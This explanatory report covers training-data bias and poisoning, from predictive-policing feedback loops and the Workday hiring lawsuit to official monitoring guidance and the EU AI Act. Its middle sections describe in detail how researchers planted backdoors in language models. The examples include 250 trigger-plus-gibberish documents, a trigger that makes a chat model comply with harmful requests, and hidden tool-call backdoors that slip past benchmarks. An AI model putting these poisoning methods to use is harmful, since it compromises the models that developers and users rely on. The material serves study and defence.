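"To Predict and Serve?" (Lum and Isaac, 2016) estimated drug crime in Oakland without using police data. It combined a national health survey, which asks people about drug use, with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

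Lum and Isaac fed Oakland's drug-crime records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large seller of predictive policing software. Over a simulated year, police following the algorithm's predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

The bias can also grow, because patrols generate the records that direct later patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with one officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day, the officer's chance of going to a neighbourhood equals that neighbourhood's share of the recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime there, it is added to the records used the next day.

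Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to neighbourhood A or B, but the file starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B. The officer goes to A on about 60% of days, so about 60% of the new records also come from A. The new data seems to confirm the old data, although crime is equally common in both places. Chance finds shift A's share of the records, especially early on, and it eventually settles at a level that depends on luck and the starting records.

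If the neighbourhoods differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of records so far, and λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> the chances of finding a crime on a visit. Then:

- A's expected share of the new records is *n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>);
- A's true share of crime is λ<sub>A</sub> / (λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>).

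If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, a fair split would send 52% of patrols to B. In the model, this small difference compounds until B receives all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues ran the model with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the model ended up sending 100% there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it, even though the researchers assumed that residents reported crime at its true rate.

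The proposed correction is to discard some of the records. If police spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the system drops 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If *p* is A's share of patrols and λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> are the true crime rates, the system keeps records from A at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)λ<sub>A</sub> and from B at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)λ<sub>B</sub>. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) cancels, so the ratio of records matches the true ratio of crime. In simulations, this also brought PredPol's predictions close to the true split, though they remained noisy.

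The correction depends on provenance, because it requires knowing how often the police patrolled each area. A check for data drift, a change over time in the data's statistical properties, might show that A's share of records was rising, but not whether the cause was a change in crime or in patrols. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise. For example, officers might search more people per hour in A, which a log of patrol hours won't show.

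PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crime, explaining in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is close to what Lum and Isaac had found. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers reply that they chose drug crime because health surveys provide a comparison. That is a good reason to use it as a test, but it doesn't show how biased the records are for crimes such as car theft, which victims usually report.

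Critics also pointed out that the estimates placed drug crime at users' homes, although people don't always take drugs where they live. The researchers answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. They added that the feedback loop would occur even if their map of drug use were wrong.

Neither study used predictions that police had received. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but it does not suggest that either was fair, since analysts often work from the same police records.

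Lum and Isaac mention a similar loop at Google, which once estimated flu outbreaks from searches. The system overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014, and many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who were not ill. Attackers can also exploit a system that keeps learning from new data. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with abusive messages, which became part of its training data, and Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within a day.

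### Age and gender in language models

Language models learn from text and have no single label like "cost", so their biases are harder to trace to particular records. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines a bias about the ages of women and men, which can be checked against facts. Age is easier to verify than most subjects of stereotypes, and the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men.

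The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. They also tested nine language models. GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, tended to associate roles it linked with men, such as "chairman of the board", with older age as well. The correlation across 3,495 social categories was 0.87.

Some of this is historical bias in the strict sense. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male celebrities. The site recorded the ages accurately, and the gap probably reflects whom the entertainment industry hires and promotes.

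In production and service industries, working women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but in Google's pictures of ordinary jobs, the men were older. The researchers could compare only whole industries, because the census has no combined age and gender figures for individual occupations.

In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Half were for women's names and half for men's, and the names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

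ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, although young women scored higher than young men. The extra benefit for men was only 0.04 points per year of age, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. The analysis held occupation and name constant, but some of the difference may reflect the greater experience ChatGPT had written into men's résumés.

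The study shows that online media and language models share a bias, but it doesn't trace the bias in ChatGPT to particular training data. The researchers did not have that data, and they leave the causes to future work. Fine-tuning could also have strengthened or weakened the bias. Counting the men and women in the data would not have revealed it, because the bias concerns how age and gender occur together.

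The bias may also spread through the people who see it. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants searched Google for a picture of someone in a given occupation and estimated the average age of people who do that job. Those who chose a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man. Such beliefs could end up in later training data if they influence what people write and photograph, but the experiment did not test this.

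### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent dispute over AI hiring tools, Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday, is still in court. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

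On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the claims recently added to the lawsuit against Workday to proceed, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. One of them alleges that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

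The age claims have progressed furthest. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants to pursue them together, and the group now has more than 15,000 members, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group, which would leave its members to sue individually. The court has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027.

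Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. It told reporters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability", and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

The plaintiffs argue that the tools reproduce patterns in historical hiring data, but their allegations do not establish what the training data contained. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that it could succeed if the alleged facts are true. Even proof that older applicants were rejected more often would not show that the training data was the cause, since the cause could be the employers' own criteria or differences between the applicants.

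Workday's reply does not settle the question either. The health-care algorithm was biased even though it did not use patients' race, and the problem with Amazon's tool went beyond openly gendered words. Testing is a better defence, but its value depends on what Workday compared. Sellers describes Stanford University research in which a hiring tool could pass a bias audit on overall figures and still systematically screen out some groups.

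### Why the cases cannot show how common such bias is

All these cases became known through unusual access or a convenient comparison. Amazon insiders talked to a journalist, PredPol had published its algorithm, and Obermeyer and colleagues called their access to a commercial system a rare opportunity. The cases are not a random sample of the models in use, and models that pass a check rarely make the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how many models have such biases.

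Of these case studies, the health-care study comes closest to showing how widespread the problem is. An actuarial society evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted costs, and the industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. These facts indicate that using cost as the label is common, but they don't show how large the resulting bias is in each product.

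Hiring is harder to study. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, but there have been few lawsuits, possibly because applicants often don't know that software assessed them. Hiring also has no equivalent of a blood test, because employers never see how well the people they rejected would have done the job. Their records therefore contain no outcome that could show a rejection was wrong. In some circumstances, as a later section explains, biased labels are provably indistinguishable from fair ones.

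## Training experiments with known amounts of contamination

Researchers who study a finished model, such as the hospital algorithm, have to work backwards from its errors to its data. If they contaminate a dataset themselves, they know which examples are bad and can train a second model on the clean version for comparison. However, the faults they plant may be simpler than real ones.

### 250 documents at every model size

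In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That percentage is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so larger models seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

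The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

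The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that switches off refusals would be measurable only after fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse.

To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. A value of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

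The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the backdoor was about as strong in both and took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents.

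Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the runs that halved or doubled only the amount of clean text also gave similar results.

The threshold of 250 poisoned documents is specific to this experiment. The researchers did not test any number between 100 and 250, or any dataset larger than 260 billion tokens. They also put the documents straight into the training set, so no filter could remove them. Documents full of random tokens are among the easier kinds of poison to filter out.

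### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. When many of these examples were in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update), the attack needed more of them in total, so the number of updates that include poisoned examples may also matter.

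Ordinary tests would not have revealed this backdoor. One backdoored Pythia model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, with *n* as the size of the dataset and β as the number of poisoned examples:

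success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* = 0.86<sup>β</sup>

By this formula, reaching a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends more on how the developer trains the model than on the size of the dataset. The German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But in the smallest dataset, a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

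More complex behaviour may also require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The poisoned examples were meant to teach it to make hidden calls to other software, and a run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more.

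The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor was hidden. The clean examples taught the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, a tester could detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. In their smaller tests, clean training weakened the backdoors. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the German backdoor's success rate. When the poisoned examples came at the start of the Llama model's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

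The researchers also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so precisely.

The researchers describe their backdoors as a narrow subset of possible backdoors, and producing gibberish or German is more a nuisance than a danger. Newer work tests more harmful behaviour at more stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) plants backdoors in the pretraining data of models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters and measures them again after each later stage of training. However, its tests with the least poison used only one run per setting.

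### When the count matters and when the share does

A poisoner who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's quality on clean text declines as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, increases. They trained matching poisoned and clean language models and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

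Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. A tenfold cut in the poisoned share reduces the damage a hundredfold if *a* is 2, but only about threefold if *a* is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent *a* should normally be 2 if the model's error changes smoothly with the share of poison. Training on clean data brings the model to a minimum of its error, and near a smooth minimum, a small change to the model raises the error only in proportion to the square of the change. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length.

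Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. To show how this could work, they exactly solve a simplified model with many features, where each example gives information about only one feature. A cut-off, τ, limits the influence of any single example. A high cut-off preserves more information from rare examples but also lets each poisoned example do more damage.

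Let *q* describe how quickly extreme examples become rarer, with a low *q* meaning that they are common. The best choice of τ then leads to one of two results:

- If each feature has only a few examples, the damage is about *K*τ<sup>−*q*</sup> + *C*ετ², and at the best cut-off it is proportional to ε<sup>*q*/(*q*+2)</sup>.
- If each feature has a great many examples, the damage is about (*A*τ<sup>−(*q*−1)</sup> + *B*ετ)², and at the best cut-off it is proportional to ε<sup>2−2/*q*</sup>.

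In both expressions, the first term is the information lost to the cut-off and the second is the effect of the poison. When *q* is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 if examples are scarce and by a factor of 100 if they are plentiful.

When examples are scarce, most features receive no poison, but any that do have too little clean data to outweigh it. Every feature receives some poison when examples are plentiful, but the clean data dilutes it.

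These findings are consistent with the 250-document result, because Halder and colleagues measured quality on clean text, which a backdoor barely affects. Their reasoning suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters for backdoors. A trigger that never appears in clean text resembles a feature with no clean examples, so another 100 billion clean tokens would add no evidence about what should follow it and would do little to dilute the poison. The comparison is loose because the theory doesn't model backdoors, and Halder and colleagues say its link to real language models still rests on unproven assumptions.

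The share of poisoned documents should matter more when poisoned and clean text contain different answers to the same question, because each extra clean document then weakens the poison's effect.

### Medical misinformation

False claims about vaccines can poison a model without a trigger, and they compete with accurate text on the same subject. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes how Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took only 2,000 articles and increased the model's harmful content by 4.8%.

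The 0.001% is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. The false articles made up a larger share of the training text about vaccines, and that share is probably more relevant to the model's answers. The result comes from a dataset of one size, so it doesn't show whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a dataset ten times larger.

Unlike the gibberish documents, these articles read like ordinary medical prose, so a monitor would have to check their claims against a reliable source. Testing the finished model may not reveal the misinformation. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes a poisoning study in which models trained on medical misinformation could still do well on common benchmarks.

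### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for bias in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use and damaged them in controlled ways. Five are tables of records about income, reoffending, violent crime, employment and credit, one contains chest X-rays, and one contains photographs of skin conditions.

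To create representation bias, the researchers removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, for example by recording a woman with a high income as having a low one. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times.

Their main measure is how far the disadvantaged group's true positive rate falls below the other group's, which the table gives in percentage points. Among a group's members whose test label is positive, the true positive rate is the share that the model also labels positive.

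| Dataset and grouping | No added bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Violent crime, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
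| Credit, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than 3 points, but flipping 20% of its positive labels widened the gap by up to 13 points. The figures above come from logistic regression (a simple statistical model) for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. Other models and fairness measures gave broadly similar results.

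Removing a group entirely sometimes caused harm. Without any women in the training data, the income gap rose from 8 points to 21, the same size as when the researchers flipped a fifth of women's positive labels. The X-ray gap also grew, possibly because women made up nearly half of that dataset and removing them left much less data to learn from.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data, but they rightly warn against using this as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts". A model trained on men's employment records may work for women if schooling and age predict employment in much the same way for both. The groups differ more in other tasks, such as Suresh and Guttag's heart attack example, where the model missed cases in women until its developer added more women's records.

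The original labels also limit the experiment. The researchers treated the untouched test data as unbiased only in the sense that they had added nothing to it, so any historical or label bias in the original records remains in every column of the table.

The researchers also combined the two faults. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out altogether than when it was included. They take this to mean that a group may be better off missing from the data than present with biased labels. The evidence is thin, because in five of those six comparisons the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The exception was marital status, where leaving the group out made the gap 13 points smaller.

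### Proxies and the Data Bias Profile

Label bias did the most damage in datasets with strong proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict a person's group from the other features. A score of 0.5 meant the model did no better than guessing, and 1 was perfect. The score was 0.998 for the X-rays, 0.985 for the violent crime data and 0.68 for the employment data.

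A model can apply the biased labels to one group alone when proxies for group membership are strong. If the proxies are weak, it can't tell the groups apart well, so it becomes less likely to give anyone a positive label. In the employment data, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels also lowered the white majority's true positive rate, so the gap stayed small while the model missed more qualified people in both groups. Removing proxies can therefore narrow the gap between groups even though the labels are still biased.

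The researchers propose a Data Bias Profile, a short set of measurements to publish with a dataset. It measures the difference between the groups' shares of the data, the strength of the proxies, and label bias. To measure label bias, a developer trains a model on the dataset and checks how reliably it ranks positive cases above negative ones, both within each group and across groups. Worse ranking for the disadvantaged group suggests that the labels are biased.

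In tests with planted bias, each measure responded mainly to the fault it was designed to detect, although the label measure barely moved on the reoffending data. None of the measures requires outside data, so they are practical for developers. However, the label measure most easily detects wrong labels that don't fit the pattern of the others. If managers always hold women to a higher standard, a model can predict their labels very well, so the measure might miss them.

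The profile also has no threshold for how much bias is too much. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

### Collecting more data with biased labels

Developers often respond to an unfair model by collecting more examples. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens when the new examples carry the same label bias. They used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label next, and compared five methods, some of them designed to reduce unfairness.

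The researchers first used the same census income data as Ceccon and colleagues, in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women had high incomes. They imagined that a developer wanted to predict something other than income, such as a person's economic contribution, and created a second set of labels in which women were positive as often as men. They trained the models on the recorded incomes, starting with 10 people and adding one at a time up to 200, then scored them against both sets of labels.

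The models seemed more accurate for women than for men when their predictions were compared with the recorded incomes, and with one of the fairness methods this gap shrank as the data grew. They were less accurate for women when the predictions were compared with the second set of labels, and the gap widened.

For example, a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right for about 90% of women according to the recorded labels, but for only about two thirds according to the second set, which labels a third of women as high-income. A model trained on more data copies the recorded pattern more closely.

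This also undermined the fairness methods. One of them collects more examples from the group with the lower accuracy, which was men according to the recorded labels. The method that looked fairest on the recorded labels was the least fair on the second set.

The income test depends on an invented set of true labels, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it measures anyone's real contribution. Their second test used 1,471 tweets, each of which about 10 people had labelled as offensive or not. For each tweet, they kept the label from the person whose errors differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. As more of these labels came in, the gap in accuracy appeared to close, but it was growing when measured against a more careful set of labels. They describe this selection as a worst case, so the test shows that the problem can occur with real labels, but not how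 often.

### Dataset size and the kind of error

A larger dataset did not reliably protect models in either group of experiments. Including clean text in the same training run did little to weaken a backdoor, and extra records with biased labels made the models more biased. Clean examples that contradict the fault are more useful. English answers to German questions weakened the German backdoor, and new labels from a fairer source could similarly correct a biased model.

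The gibberish backdoor needed only 0.00016% of the largest dataset, whereas Ceccon and colleagues flipped at least 20% of a group's positive labels. They varied only the share of wrong labels, so their results don't show whether a fixed number would have the same effect in a larger dataset. It probably wouldn't, because correct labels for similar people counteract biased ones, while nothing in the clean data counteracts a rare trigger. For bias, the kind of error mattered more than the number of people affected. Losing four fifths of a group's records usually did less harm than mislabelling a fifth of its positive cases.

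A monitor would therefore need to look for different things in the two cases. Each of the 250 gibberish documents is easy to recognize as wrong when read, but hard to find among millions of others. Flipped labels are far more common, but each one looks like an ordinary record of a woman with a low income.

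## What official guidance, law and practitioners say monitoring involves

Dataset monitoring has to combine several checks, because no single one finds both a handful of planted documents and thousands of unfair labels. The fullest official account of these checks is *AI Data Security*, joint guidance that NSA, CISA and FBI (2025) wrote with cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

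The guidance is advice, but the European Union's AI Act will make some of the same work compulsory. Together they imply nine steps, though neither document lists them in this form. The steps are easiest to follow with the earlier example of a company that trains a model on 10,000 past job applications.

### Purpose, population and provenance

The programme starts with a written statement of what the model is for and whom it will assess. The company might write that the model will rank applicants for its jobs in one country, and that half of those applicants are women. The company needs this reference population to judge whether a file with 10% women is unrepresentative. If the company later opens an office abroad, the reference population changes even though the file stays the same.

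The second step is to record provenance. NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to log data's path through an AI system. They recommend an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones. In the hiring file, each record would show which recruitment system it came from, who made the decision and who corrected it later. This would expose the 20 forged applicants but not the unfair rejections, because those are genuine records.

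Provenance is harder to establish when a company builds on a model that someone else trained. The agencies suggest asking the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate, because a developer that has never checked for poisoned data can truthfully sign it.

### What a hash and a signature prove

The third step is to hash and sign the data. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If a developer calculates the hash at collection and gets the same result before training, the data has not changed in between.

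A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the company calculated the original hash, not that the data was sound to begin with. If someone adds the 20 forged applicants later, the hashes will differ, but they will match if the forgeries or unfair decisions were already in the file.

An image that fails its hash check hasn't necessarily been tampered with, because images on the web often change for harmless reasons such as resizing. The NSA, CISA and FBI tell anyone who downloads an image collection to discard every item that fails the check. For LAION-400M, that would have meant discarding more than 40% of the images within five months of its release.

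An attacker who can change both the file and its recorded hash can make the two match. Digital signatures make this much harder. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the new version.

A signature shows who approved a version, but not whether that person was careful or honest. An employee with a valid key can sign poisoned data. Content credentials, signed records of a picture's origin and edits, have the same limitation. The agencies quote an earlier guide's warning that this information alone does not show whether content is "true".

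### Checks on format, make-up and labels

The next step is to check the format and look for duplicates. A format check finds missing fields, broken metadata (the information that describes each record) and inconsistent units. Duplicates matter because a person who appears three times has three times the influence on the model. Near-duplicates are harder to find because they can differ in formatting, abbreviations or spelling.

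The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest trusting an image and its caption from the web only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites. Deduplication deletes the copies that this check counts, so a developer has to count them before deduplicating.

Agreement between websites is also weak evidence if the same people run them, as with the Pravda network, or if one copies another, as many sites copy Chinese state media.

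The fifth step is to compare the make-up of the file with the reference population, using measures that the next section explains. This requires the company to know which groups its applicants belong to, but European law restricts the use of some of that information.

The sixth step is to audit the labels. People relabel a sample of cases without seeing the original labels, or the developer compares the labels with an outside measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with diagnoses and blood tests. This takes much more work than a headcount. The joint guidance recommends regular audits of training data, but its measures against bias don't include checking whether a label such as medical cost is a good stand-in for illness.

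### Freezing a version and watching new data

Once the data passes these checks, the developer saves a fixed version with its own signed hash. The training log should record which version each model was trained on. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, they recommend stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

The eighth step is to monitor new data. According to the agencies, developers need to verify and validate a system each time they add new data or user feedback. New data can be harmful, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users' abuse, and it can also carry the model's own mistakes, as in predictive policing.

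The last step is to make sure the company can restore a clean version of the data. If it discovers in March that someone added forged records in January, it needs the December file. The agencies recommend storing each changed item as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, so that the company can reconstruct that file.

Restoring the data does not repair the model, which still contains what it learned from the forgeries. The company has to retrain the model or go back to an older one. Retraining a small hiring model may take minutes, but pretraining a large language model takes weeks or months, so its developer has good reason to keep earlier versions of the model as well as the data.

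### The joint guidance on poisoning, bias and drift

The joint guidance covers deliberate tampering, statistical bias and data drift. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend countering poisoning with software that looks for unusual records, data cleaning before every training run, and secure systems for collecting and processing data. They also suggest having several models vote on an answer, so that unaffected models can outvote a poisoned one. This works only if most of the models are unaffected, so it offers little protection when they were all trained on the same data.

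For sites such as Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them before a snapshot. They concede that the review depends on volunteers recognising malicious edits, and that subtle ones may look valid.

The agencies also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. This may help against false claims, which accurate text can contradict. It is poor advice against backdoors, which extra clean text did little to weaken in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The agencies limit the advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 poisoned documents among millions would meet that condition.

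The section on bias uses a NIST definition, under which a system is biased when it shows "systematically inaccurate behavior". The agencies recommend auditing regularly, using representative data, attending to unusual cases, and collecting biased outputs to guide later audits and training. They also advise keeping training and test sets separate.

An organisation that uses this definition could overlook historical bias like that of the hospital algorithm, whose cost predictions were accurate. Under the guidance, data should also represent all the information relevant to a topic, which is different from representing the people a model will assess.

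Data drift often has ordinary causes, such as a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, a new kind of malware appearing, or a merger changing which files employees usually open. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing data distributions, correcting errors and retraining regularly on current data. However, each new batch of training data is another opportunity for poisoning. The agencies also offer a rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack by the speed of the change, which the next section examines.

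The agencies are least confident about data from web crawls, which have no trusted curators and no original copies to hash. They call filtering by the developers of large models "a best-effort endeavor" and say prescribing precise methods is currently impractical. They advise organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data until there is some system for establishing trust. Few organisations could follow this advice and still train a large language model, since models such as Olmo 3 get nearly all their pretraining documents from Common Crawl.

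### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main rules on training data apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

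Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of Article 10. Training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used and, as far as the intended purpose requires, take account of the place and setting where the system will be used.

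The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", but it requires providers to have suitable practices for recording where data came from, labelling and cleaning it, and identifying gaps. They must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". In the hospital case, this would have made the developer write down that cost stood for medical need.

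Article 10 also requires providers to examine data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. This requirement covers more than the joint guidance's definition, since accurate records can still lead to discrimination. It gives analysts a legal standard to apply, though it doesn't settle every dispute about historical bias.

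Article 15 covers poisoning and requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their behaviour. The required protections include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, the problem Ensign and colleagues modelled in predictive policing. Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 mentions hashes or signatures.

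### The July 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

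Systems already on the market get a further exemption. Articles 10 and 15 will generally not apply to a hiring tool launched before December 2027 unless the provider significantly changes its design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation also links Article 15 to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. An introductory note limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, so protection against poisoning may depend on what that declaration includes.

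### Sensitive data and Article 4a

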